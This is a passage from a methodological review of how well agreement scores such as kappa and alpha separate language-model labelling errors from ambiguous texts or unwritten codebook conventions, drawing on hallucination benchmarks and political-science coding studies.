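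Two of the researchers read each explanation and answered two questions: was the reasoning correct, and was anything about the case debatable? Their answers determined the category:

| The two graders' answers | Category | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable | Mislabelled | 117 |
| Both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable | Model error | 68 |
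| Any other combination | Ambiguous | 159 |

The model was clearly wrong in only 20% of these disputes, the original label was wrong in 34%, and the other 46% were ambiguous. Often the ambiguity arose because the document gave incomplete information, such as a surname where the statement used a full name. Others depended on a phrase with several meanings, on knowledge from outside the document or on whether a rounded number was close enough. Seo and colleagues sorted the model errors into overlooked details, misinterpreted evidence, overgeneralisation and numerical mistakes. They had no category for invented evidence, so these errors seem to have been mostly misreadings.

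The 20% would be a poor estimate for disputes in general, because the AI judges had already removed about half of them, the ones with weaker explanations. If the model was wrong in every dispute the judges removed, model errors would make up about 60% of all disputes. The graders also saw the model's argument before deciding, which may sometimes have persuaded them.

The grading shows how hard it is to recognise ambiguity. The two graders initially agreed on only 52% of the cases. In 106 cases, they gave opposite answers about whether the reasoning was correct, even though neither thought the case was debatable. Seo and colleagues reviewed these cases to find simple mistakes. It is risky to rely on a single grader to say which cases are open to dispute, because people can feel certain about a case on which someone equally careful disagrees.

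Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth. On the ambiguous examples, scored against their original labels, OpenAI's o1 had an F1 of 9.4 out of 100, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5. Seo and colleagues suspect that benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently. Their selection method must also have lowered capable models' scores, because an example could enter this set only if at least one capable model had rejected its label, and other capable models were likely to reject it too.

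In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had several models label 160 examples from each of four data sets about whether a text is consistent with its source. When the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers examined the example without seeing either label.

On average, the models' labels differed from 28% of the original labels in the four data sets. The researchers decided that 13% of the original labels were wrong, which accounts for nearly half of the disagreements. This share ranged from about 28% for a data set of paraphrases to 62% for one of dialogues. It was higher when the models were more confident, and above 95% confidence, more than two-thirds of the disagreements came from human errors.

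But the two researchers often disagreed at first. Their kappa was 0.486 before they discussed their differences and 0.851 afterwards. Nahum and colleagues also recruited crowd workers online and gave them no special training. These workers had a kappa of 0.074 on a broader set of examples and about zero on the disputed ones, which is a strong reason not to treat a majority vote of untrained workers as the truth about hallucinations.

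The researchers ultimately had to label each text either consistent or inconsistent, so some of the "errors" they corrected may have been defensible readings. In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to check is "She is the nominee in 2016." The researchers changed the label from "inconsistent" to "consistent". Their reading is the natural one, but a strict grader might object that the sentence doesn't say who "she" is or what she is the nominee for. Seo and colleagues filtered out statements that nobody could verify without knowing what a word such as "this" referred to.

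With the new labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first and DeBERTa-v3, an older and smaller model, fell from second to eighth. DeBERTa-v3 had trained on the original labels, so it may have learned their mistakes, as the neural network did in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. But the procedure also favoured the large models. Nahum and colleagues changed a label only where the models' combined answer disagreed with it, so every correction turned a supposed model error into a correct answer. Mistakes that the models shared with the original graders stayed in the data. The models were probably better than their original scores suggested, but by how much is uncertain.

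### Stating what counts as true

Some disagreements would disappear if researchers stated what they were checking a model's output against. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge might call it correct.

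Their unified definition requires a researcher to specify the "reference world" that determines what is true, the part of it available to the model, and a "conflict policy" for sources that disagree. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

In the disagreement about the green jacket, the claim about the Masters is true if the reference world includes general knowledge about golf. If that world contains only the news report, the claim is unknown, unless the researcher decides that anything missing from the report is false.

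That last decision affects most of the unfaithful sentences in VeriGray. About 15% of its sentences are unfaithful, including about 12% that are fabricated, which by definition the document doesn't contradict. If a researcher treats unsupported claims as unknown, these fabricated sentences are not hallucinations under the unified definition. If the researcher treats unsupported claims as false, the harmless addition about the Masters counts as false too. A researcher who wants to penalise inventions but allow background knowledge about golf needs a more detailed rule.

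Graders need a rule for conflicts between the document and the facts, because the document itself may be wrong. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a passage claims that water has a smell, and a model's summary calls water odourless. They count this as a hallucination because the passage takes priority over the facts. Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the document and outside knowledge never conflict. Their logic depends on this assumption because contradictory premises imply every sentence, so if the two did conflict, any unsupported sentence would meet the condition for Out-Dependent.

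The unified definition is less clear about guessing. Formally, any false claim is a hallucination, so a wrong guess on AA-Omniscience would count. But Liu and colleagues also want to exclude cases where a model may know it is uncertain but answers confidently because training rewarded confidence. A grader who sees only the answer can't tell such a guess from a sincere mistake.

Liu and colleagues recommend testing models in artificial worlds where a computer can determine what is true. In chess, for example, a program can use the position and the rules to check a model's claim that White can capture the queen. This removes the need for human graders, but only for claims that a program can check.

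Graders could agree to use only the news report as the source of truth and to treat any unsupported date as false, and still disagree about the sentence on the factory in Xiamen. They would have to decide whether the summary gives 2007 as the date of the protests or of the relocation. Liu and colleagues leave this step, turning sentences into claims, to whoever designs the test.

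## Can an agreement score tell a model's mistake from another reading of the text?

A grader has to read a summary to find out what it claims about the factory in Xiamen, but a researcher calculates kappa or alpha from a table that contains only labels. If two different causes of disagreement produce the same table, they also produce the same score, whichever formula the researcher uses.

### Three studies with the same kappa

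Suppose three researchers each have a person and a model label 100 sentences as "threat" or "no threat". In every study, the two coders disagree on 20 sentences, 10 in each direction, and each coder labels 50 sentences as "threat". The counts are the same as for the crisis speeches, so kappa is 0.60 in all three studies.

In study A, the 20 disputed sentences are ambiguous, like the one about the cold winter. Both coders chose defensible readings.

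In study B, the 20 sentences are clear, and the model invented evidence for its labels. It supported ten labels with threats the minister never made, and the other ten with made-up reassurances that seemed to cancel real threats.

In study C, the codebook leaves two questions open: whether taking away a benefit counts as harm, and whether an ally belongs to the speaker's "own side". During training, the researcher told the human coders that lost benefits don't count and that allies do, but never added this to the codebook. The model didn't misread or invent anything, but it applied the opposite answer to both questions, so it labelled ten sentences about cancelled agreements as threats and ten about what an ally would do as "no threat".

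Each researcher then brings in a second human with the same training as the first. In study A, the second human agrees with the first on ten of the disputed sentences and with the model on the other ten, and the split is even in both directions of disagreement. In studies B and C, the second human agrees with the first on every disputed sentence.

| Study | Cause of the 20 disagreements | First human and model | Second human and model | Two humans |
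|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ambiguous sentences | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | Invented evidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| C | Unwritten convention | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

We can tell A from B by adding a second human coder. In A, the second human agrees with the model as often as with the first human, so there is little reason to blame the model rather than the first human. But B and C have the same three kappas, and adding ten more humans with the same training would not make their kappas differ.

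Even the scores in study A don't prove that the sentences are ambiguous. The labels would be the same if each sentence contained a local idiom and the first human knew all 20, the second knew half, and the model knew none. The model would then be wrong 20 times.

Xu and colleagues use extra human coders to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task. They attribute a share h / (h + m) of the model's departures from the reference labels to the task and the rest to the model, where h is the rate at which people depart from those labels and m is the model's rate. They designed the method for ordered scales and apply it separately to near and distant misses, but the arithmetic also works for two categories. In study A, the second human departs from the first human's labels on 10% of the sentences and the model on 20%. The formula attributes about 7 of the model's 20 departures to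 the task, although all 20 sentences were ambiguous. In study C, it attributes all 20 departures to the model, although the model made no errors.

### What statistical models have to assume

A researcher can get from agreement to accuracy by adding assumptions, and Uebersax (1989), in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, describes probability models for doing this. In a simple version, threats and non-threats are equally common, and two equally accurate coders make their mistakes independently. They match when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability p:

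> agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For an agreement of 0.80, p is about 0.89. But 0.11 also solves the equation, because two coders who are nearly always wrong about a yes-or-no question will agree just as often. More elaborate models have the same problem. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation*, a 2008 paper on genetic testing, explains that two "mirror image" solutions usually fit the results equally well. Choosing between them is typically easy, since a test that detects 90% of cases is more plausible than one with a 90% false-positive rate, but that judgment relies on knowledge from outside the ratings.

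Kappa also relies on an assumption about unclear items. In *The Meaning of Kappa*, Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996) imagines a coder who always labels clear items the same way and labels unclear ones at random. This model has three unknowns: the share of items that are clear, the share of clear items that are positive, and the probability that the coder labels an unclear item positive. A two-by-two table in which both ratings have the same totals provides only two equations. The third comes from kappa's assumption that positive labels are equally common among clear and unclear items.

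For the crisis speeches, that assumption implies that 60% of the sentences are clear. But the same table could arise if only 37.5% were clear, none of those were threats, and each coder independently labelled the remaining sentences "threat" 80% of the time. The coders would then agree on 40 threats even though no sentence was clearly a threat.

More ratings of the same items can help. In one of Guggenmoos-Holzmann's examples, a pathologist examined 70 prostate biopsies three times, and kappa was 0.79. A statistical model without kappa's extra assumption estimated that only 65% of the biopsies were clear. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, but adding the assumption made the model fit the data significantly worse. Even with repeated ratings, a biopsy that the pathologist misdiagnosed every time would count as clear.

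### When kappa is below zero

Suppose the human coder's spreadsheet has a column headed "Free of threats", and the researcher shortens this to "Threats" in the model's prompt. With the full heading, the model would have matched the human on 90 of 100 sentences, for a kappa of 0.80. With the shortened one, "yes" means the opposite of what it means in the human's column, so the two match on only ten sentences and kappa is −0.80, even though every quotation the model gives as evidence is genuine.

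If a model invented its evidence without regard to the sentences, its labels would be unrelated to the human's, and kappa would usually be close to zero. A strongly negative kappa is therefore evidence that the model read the texts, because it would be very unlikely to disagree with the human so consistently by chance. This is another reason to avoid "Hallucinate", Camporese and colleagues' name for kappa values below zero.

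Human coders can produce scores slightly below zero even when no model is involved. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the three authors separately labelled 100 political texts for emotive rhetoric, using the same codebook. Each pair agreed on 53% of the texts on average, and their alpha was −0.022.

### Mistakes that all the coders share

A high score can hide errors if the coders tend to make the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the reference label was the majority answer of 100 people.

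All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If they had made their mistakes independently, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. The models gave unanimous answers on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with the 0.02% expected if their mistakes were independent. Because agreement was perfect on all 319 pairs, it could not be used to tell which of those answers were wrong.

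Kohli also estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

> effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became more correlated, and the panel was equivalent to only 1.9 votes.

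Kohli counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the human majority, so some of these "errors" may have been defensible readings. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole pattern. The panel was worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 2.0 on a test where the models chose the better of two responses and the correct choices were fixed in advance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions with an answer key. The study compared 71 models on questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

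Using a model's answers as the reference labels distorts the results, because this judge model marks wrong answers correct when they match its own and marks right answers wrong on questions it would have missed. In Kim and colleagues' tests, judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

Models also share errors in newer tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, but the best single model got 90.5%.

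Models can also agree for reasons unrelated to how well they read the texts. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that they may have seen the same test questions in training or acquired the same habits from related training methods. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example of such a habit. When model judges rated how verbose a response was, their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The judges seem to have relied much more on length than the human raters did, and a high agreement score between the judges would not have revealed this.

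Agreement between people who grade a model's output doesn't measure the output's quality either. For *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two native speakers of Persian graded how models handled idioms and proverbs. They agreed most often about Qwen3-235B, on 94% of its outputs, although it had a high hallucination rate. The paper's explanation is that obvious inventions are easy to recognise, while stronger models make subtler mistakes. However, the graders' kappa for Qwen3-235B was only 0.58, the lowest of the six models, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4.1. If most of Qwen3-235B's outputs got the same grade, the prevalence problem could explain why it had the highest percentage agreement but the lowest kappa.

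### A rule that raises agreement but misses threats

The researcher in study A could raise all three kappas to 1.00 by adding a line to the codebook: "If the sentence does not name the harm, choose 'no threat'." If the 40 undisputed threats all name the harm and the 20 ambiguous sentences only hint at it, every coder will now find exactly 40 threats.

But if ministers meant 15 of the 20 hints as threats, the true total is 55, and the study misses more than a quarter of them. The error could also change the study's conclusion. If ministers prefer hints to open threats before elections, the researcher might find that threats become rarer when they actually become more common. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category can increase agreement while reducing validity.

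### What agreement scores do show

Agreement between people who code separately shows whether a codebook gives reproducible results. In the 14 political science studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, the three human coders' alphas ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. Another team could probably reproduce most of the negative campaigning labels, but not the emotive rhetoric labels. These scores are for codebooks that Nakamura and colleagues wrote from the published articles. The original teams may have had better instructions, and trained coders would probably have agreed more.

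A comparison with human–human agreement can show that a model's coding needs checking. On the seven tasks where the human coders' alpha was above 0.4, their average alpha with each other was 0.61. Twelve of the 13 models had average alphas with the humans between 0.47 and 0.64, while Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, scored lower. If people agree with each other but not with the model, ambiguous texts are an unlikely explanation. The model may be making mistakes, as in study B, or the people may share a convention that the model doesn't follow, as in study C. Nakamura and colleagues made an unwritten convention less likely by not training the coders or letting them discuss difficult cases. But all three coders were doctoral students at Harvard with training in political science, so they may still have shared some assumptions.

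Separate scores for each category show where to look for problems. In the study of students' comments on code, kappa for the security category was 0.11 for GPT-5 and 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4, but 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.66 for Qwen3-Max. Since two models applied this category fairly well, the comments and the codebook probably don't fully explain the low scores. No model scored above 0.44 on the category for unclear answers, so its definition is a more likely source of disagreement. Someone would have to read the comments to confirm either suspicion.

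The row and column totals show whether one coder uses a label more often than another. GPT-5's totals would have shown that it marked every comment as naming a variable. People also differ in this way. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated the same 168 images, and their average ratings ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. But totals can miss differences that cancel out. In study C, the model and the humans each found 50 threats, although the model was more likely to count lost benefits and less likely to count allies.

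Scores before and after a revision can show whether a new codebook made coding more consistent. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for recognising when a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, rules for what to include or exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. When the same three people relabelled the same texts, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B agreed less, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

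An increase from 0.27 to 0.64 is large, but the human coders had written the new rules themselves and had already seen the texts. New coders and new texts would better test whether the instructions work on their own. A researcher would also have to check that the new rules still measure the intended concept, since an arbitrary rule can raise agreement just as much.

### Is human agreement a ceiling for models?

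Some researchers argue that a model can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. If so, human–human agreement would show how much disagreement is unavoidable in the task, and a researcher could attribute any further disagreement to the model. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, a 2016 study of how people and programs judged the tone of tweets, makes a version of this claim its main hypothesis. In three of its collections, including the Polish and Slovenian ones, the classifiers came close to the level of human agreement.

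The claim fails even in a simple case. Suppose half of the sentences are threats, and two people each mislabel one sentence in ten, independently of each other. Their kappa is 0.64. A model that makes no mistakes agrees with each person on 90% of the sentences, for a kappa of 0.80. This kappa is higher because only the person's mistakes reduce it, not the mistakes of two people. Under these assumptions, a model exceeds human–human agreement if it makes fewer independent mistakes than a person does, and the highest kappa it can reach is the square root of the human–human kappa, which is 0.80 here.

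Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform. They represented each text by a number and had two simulated annotators label it. A higher number made a "yes" more likely, but the labels contained a lot of randomness. Both annotators labelled 100 test texts, and each labelled half of another 1,000 texts used to train a simple statistical model. On the test texts, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's average kappa with them was about 0.35.

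The model could also exceed human agreement when the annotators had different thresholds for saying "yes". It did worse than the annotators if it lacked information that strongly influenced their decisions. Richie and colleagues cite an earlier review by Boguslav and Cohen, which found 20 real systems in six papers that exceeded human agreement.

Language models can also agree with human coders more than the coders agree with each other. On the seven tasks where Nakamura and colleagues' coders agreed least, the coders' average alpha with each other was 0.28, while every model except Mistral 7B averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. A researcher who treated 0.28 as the ceiling would conclude that a model that scored 0.29 had no room to improve, although other models scored higher.

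Comparing a model with a label that combines several people's ratings can make the model look better than it is, because combining ratings removes some of the individual mistakes. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, the average weighted kappa between two people was 0.531. A model judge scored 0.729 against the majority rating of the four people, but 0.532 to 0.581 against each person. The individual scores are the fair comparison with 0.531, and they suggest the judge was about as reliable as another person.

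*SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models rate scientific figures, warns about the same mistake. Its best system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two human raters came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. A person would also usually be closer to an average than to another individual, so these figures don't show that the system is better than a person.

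A fairer method is to compare each person with the combined rating as well. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) did this by drawing simulated participants from the human answers 1,000 times and measuring how well each one matched the combined answers. It used the average as an estimated upper limit for models, but notes that they may exceed it. A model could exceed it by making fewer mistakes than a typical participant.

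Human agreement still helps predict a model's score. In Richie and colleagues' simulations, the model tended to score higher when the annotators agreed more, with a correlation of 0.48. *SemClinBr*, a 2022 paper on Brazilian clinical notes, quotes an earlier team's view that annotator agreement indicates how hard a task is but doesn't limit how well a system can perform.

But exceeding human agreement doesn't prove that a model's labels are correct. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats a model's accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on its true accuracy. This makes sense if the humans' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, because the humans' mistakes will then usually lower the model's score. But if a model has learned the coders' mistakes, as the neural network did in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, its score can be higher than its true accuracy.

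## Do models and people disagree about the same texts?

An agreement score doesn't show which texts the coders disagreed about, but a researcher can find them by checking the individual labels. If a model differs from the human coders because of its own weaknesses, many of the disagreements should be on texts that people find easy. If the cause is ambiguous texts or gaps in the codebook, people should also disagree with each other about those texts.

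Nakamura and colleagues tested this on 14 political science tasks and concluded that models and people struggle with the same texts. The evidence for that is good, but their inference that these texts are ambiguous is less certain. Many disagreements between models and people fall on texts that the people all agreed on.

### The tasks and the coders

The researchers took 13 studies from three leading journals and added one on how countries at the United Nations present climate change as a security threat. They expected this task to be hard for models because the concept is probably rare in their training data. For each study, they chose one category, such as taxes or moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts at random. Coders then judged whether each text belonged to the category, answering yes or no.

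Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), coded all 1,400 texts. The three authors coded the same texts separately. They also recruited 165 people online in the United States, and each person coded 20 texts from one task.

The three authors split two to one on only 2 of the 100 texts when coding negative campaigning, where their alpha was highest. They split on 70 when coding emotive rhetoric, where it was lowest, compared with about 75 if each had flipped a coin.

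The codebook didn't settle how to label some of the split texts. A speech about the Maldives warned that environmental damage threatened "the very survival of our people". The codebook listed existential harm as a tricky case but gave no rule for labelling it. In the British parliament, a speaker praised a colleague's "distinguished record" of campaigning for local health care, and the coders had to decide whether this routine courtesy counted as emotive rhetoric.

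Another example looks less ambiguous. It attacks a bill to ban pistol sales in California, and the category was gun control. Unless the codebook defined gun control unusually, at least one author probably made a mistake.

### Comparing models with a held-out human

To find out whether the models did worse on the texts that people disagreed about, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one author's labels at a time. They called a text clear if the other two authors agreed on it and ambiguous if they didn't. They then measured how often each model matched the labels they had set aside, and averaged the results over all three authors.

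In the seven tasks where human alpha was above 0.4, the models matched the held-out author on about 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. In the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

The models also disagreed more with each other on texts that divided people. The measure here was Gini impurity:

> Gini impurity = 2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of models that answer yes. Suppose we pick one model's answer at random, put it back and pick again. Gini impurity is the probability that the two answers differ. With 13 models, it is 0 if they all agree, 0.14 if one dissents, 0.26 if two dissent and about 0.50 if they divide seven to six.

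In the more reliable tasks, the models' average Gini impurity was 0.075 on texts where all three authors agreed and 0.250 on texts where they split. These averages correspond roughly to one dissenting model on every second text and two on every text, respectively. In the less reliable tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

The models' agreement was 89% on clear texts, but they weren't necessarily wrong about the other 11%, because the held-out author didn't always match the other two either. In the more reliable tasks, the authors were unanimous on 565 texts and split on 135. Holding out each author in turn gives three matches for every unanimous text, or 1,695 in all. Each split text gives one mismatch, which occurs when the dissenter is held out and the other two agree. The held-out author therefore matched the other two in 1,695 of 1,830 cases, or 93%. The same calculation for the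 less reliable tasks gives 84%.

| Tasks | Held-out human, others agree | Average model, others agree | Average model, others split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alpha above 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Human alpha below 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The last column has no figure for humans because, when two people disagree and there are only two categories, the held-out human always matches exactly one of them.

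On the clear texts, the average model was only three or four percentage points behind a third human, even though the average includes weak models such as Mistral 7B. This is a strong reason not to blame the model for every mismatch. But it doesn't show that the model and the person disagreed with the other two labels for the same reasons. For example, the person might have pressed the wrong key, while the model misread a sentence.

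### Are the texts ambiguous or just difficult?

The models did worse on texts that people disagreed about, so something about the texts, or about how the rules apply to them, must have affected both people and models. Random slips by the human coders can't explain this pattern, because a disagreement caused only by one person pressing the wrong key doesn't help predict whether the model will match a third person.

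But the cause could be difficulty instead of ambiguity. Suppose 80 of 100 sentences are easy and every coder labels them correctly. The other 20 contain idioms like the minister's remark about harvest time. Each idiom has one correct label, but each coder, human or model, independently has a 30% chance of getting it wrong. A model will then match a held-out human on about 95% of the sentences where the other two humans agree and 58% of those where they split. Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern, but in this example none of the sentences is ambiguous.

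They have some evidence against this explanation. They recruited five specialists with doctorates in political science to code texts about climate security or fiscal policy. Each specialist coded 20 texts, ten on which the models disagreed least and ten on which they disagreed most. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the least contested texts and 60% on the most contested. If every contested text had one correct label, and the specialists were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, they would have been wrong about 28% of the time in their own field. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the texts or the rules left room for different answers. However, this evidence comes from only five people and 40 texts.

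The authors' own alpha rose when they used the revised codebook for texts about an adversary's domestic politics, but they had written the new rules and seen the texts before. They also recruited people online who had done neither. Ten of these recruits used the old codebook and 12 used the new one on the same 20 texts. Gini impurity was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one, so part of the disagreement must have come from the old instructions. The recruits' agreement with the authors rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance, so it is less certain that the new rules conveyed what the authors had in mind.

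The authors wrote the hypotheses, and they also decided which texts counted as ambiguous through their own labels, so it matters whether the pattern holds for other coders. In three of the 14 studies, the authors could compare their labels with the original researchers' labels for the same category. They disagreed with the original labels no more than they disagreed with each other.

They also repeated the analysis on three more studies, using the original researchers' more detailed codebooks. Two of these studies had labels from several original coders. For nostalgic rhetoric, Gini impurity among the models was 0.163 where the original coders agreed and 0.304 where they disagreed. In the other study, which had three categories, the corresponding values were 0.276 and 0.364, a difference just short of statistical significance. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to depend on the authors' judgment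 or on the codebooks they reconstructed. This is reassuring because GPT-5.5 had helped write those codebooks and was also one of the models that applied them.

Part of the contrast between clear and ambiguous texts comes from texts that are obviously irrelevant to the category. In four of the 14 tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Most texts in those tasks obviously had little to do with the category, so people and models agreed about them. A more demanding test would include only the texts that at least one coder had put in the category.

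Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether a text's length, rare words, hedging, unclear pronouns, negation or errors such as misspellings predicted disagreement. Only length had a statistically significant effect, and only on disagreement among people. They suspect that ambiguity depends on how a given passage relates to a given rule. The sentence about ending the fishing agreement fits this idea, because its wording is plain but it is hard to decide whether a lost benefit counts as harm.

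### Departures from labels that people agree on

The average model departed from the authors' majority label more often on split texts, but the authors agreed on far more texts than they split on. The published agreement rates let us estimate how often this happened. When two authors split, the third is always in the majority, so 66% agreement with the third author means that the average model sided with the majority on about two-thirds of the split texts. Working backwards from the 89% agreement on clear texts, the average model must have matched about 93% of the labels that all three authors shared.

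In the more reliable tasks, the average model departed from the majority on about 46 of the 135 split texts and 37 of the 565 unanimous ones. Nearly half of its departures were therefore on texts on which the authors had all agreed. In the less reliable tasks, the share was about a third. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but small changes in the rates would still leave some departures on unanimous texts.

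Some of the unanimous texts were probably ambiguous too, because people can agree by chance. If four in five careful coders would call a sentence a threat, three coders will all choose the same label 52% of the time. In other cases, the model may have been wrong, the authors may have shared an assumption that wasn't in the codebook, or all three may have made the same mistake.

Models sometimes fail where people agree, as they did on the students' comments about code. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, found another example in 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Two people and seven models separately coded the descriptions for six kinds of synchronised behaviour. But the models generally did better on the behaviours that people agreed about, with a correlation of 0.61 between human kappa and the models'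 F1.

But on synchronised singing, the two people had a kappa of 0.92, which implies an F1 of at least 0.92 between them. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached an F1 of only 0.75, and the average was 0.57. Most models marked behaviours as present more readily than people did, and some small ones marked them in nearly every text. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results show that models can have difficulty with the same categories as people and also make mistakes that people don't.

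A model can have the same overall kappa as a person and still disagree with labels that people agree on. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how chatbots respond when users dispute their claims. One code records whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. On this code, a model judge had a kappa of 0.52 with a human annotator, and two humans had 0.54 with each other. The paper takes the similar values as a sign that the fine distinctions are difficult for everyone.

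When the two humans agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. If the code recorded only whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched them 85.2% of the time. The humans evidently shared a way of telling a maintained claim from a modified one, or an abandoned claim from a replaced one, that the judge didn't follow. These figures don't show whether the codebook supported the humans' way of making those distinctions.

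People can also misapply the rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares how people and models labelled conversations using detailed definitions of harmful content. It examines all 91 cases in which most annotators chose one label for a user's intent and most models chose the other, and finds that the annotators had made systematic mistakes. For example, a conversation could belong to several categories, but annotators often filed it under only one, such as "Financial Harm", and didn't apply the definition of "Non-Violent Crime" they had been given. A researcher who treated the annotators' majority label as correct would have counted these cases as model errors.

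### Disagreement among models as a warning sign

Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement among models to choose which texts people should review, since finding it takes no human labels. Evidence from their online participants supports this approach. Participants disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided the models most (Gini impurity 0.38) than on those that divided them least (0.24). Nakamura and colleagues also offer a way to put bounds on a study's results if some texts remain ambiguous.

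He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, ran a similar test on transcripts of tutoring sessions. They had six models from six companies apply an early codebook of tutoring strategies to 6,595 utterances. They sorted 30 labels into three groups according to how much the models disagreed on the utterances given each label. On a separate set with expert labels, the models' combined F1 was 0.295 for the most contested group and 0.660 for the least contested. Disagreement among the models was therefore a useful guide to which labels they applied least like the experts.

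The models were much less successful at resolving their disagreements. When a model revised the codebook on its own, overall F1 rose only from 0.536 to 0.547. It rose to 0.658 when two experts first labelled some of the contested utterances and explained their decisions, which took each of them about three hours. The models could find the boundary cases but couldn't determine how the experts would label them. Even with the expert-informed codebook, F1 for the least contested group was 0.727, so models could agree with each other and still disagree with the experts.

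In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer questions about court opinions with "Unknown/Hard to Say". They chose this answer more often when three human annotators disagreed with one another. For most models, the most common mismatch was between this answer and a definite one from an annotator. If the models had been forced to choose a side, some of these mismatches would have looked like opposite readings and others would have disappeared. An "unsure" option therefore gives researchers information that a yes-or-no code loses.

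A researcher with only one model can run it several times and look for labels that change, but how well this identifies contested texts depends on the model. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven models ten times each with a setting that makes the output vary. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts the authors disagreed on and 11% of the others. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2% and 1%, so a researcher using only this model would have missed nearly all the contested texts.

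A stable answer can also be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the runs, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and unlike many coding tasks, these questions have an answer key.

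Using several models helps only if they differ enough. Seven of the 13 models in the political science study came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and related models may have similar tendencies. Even models with no known connection can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. If most models on a panel misread a text in the same way, their agreement will make the text look clear.

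### Assigning errors to the task or the model

Comparing disagreements text by text requires several labels for each text. Xu and colleagues instead use a formula that needs only two error rates to attribute part of a model's error to the task and the rest to the model. They tested it on four tasks in education: classifying learning objectives, classifying a tutor's teaching moves, rating how well a teacher builds on a student's remark, and rating the grammar of sentences by language learners.

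They treated the labels in each task as steps on an ordered scale. They called a label one step from the reference a boundary error, and a label two or more steps away a conceptual error. Suppose we rated the minister's sentences as "no threat", "hint", "threat" or "ultimatum". Calling a hint a threat would be a boundary error, while calling the thanks to the dockworkers an ultimatum would be a conceptual error. The distinction is useful because larger errors usually distort a study's results more.

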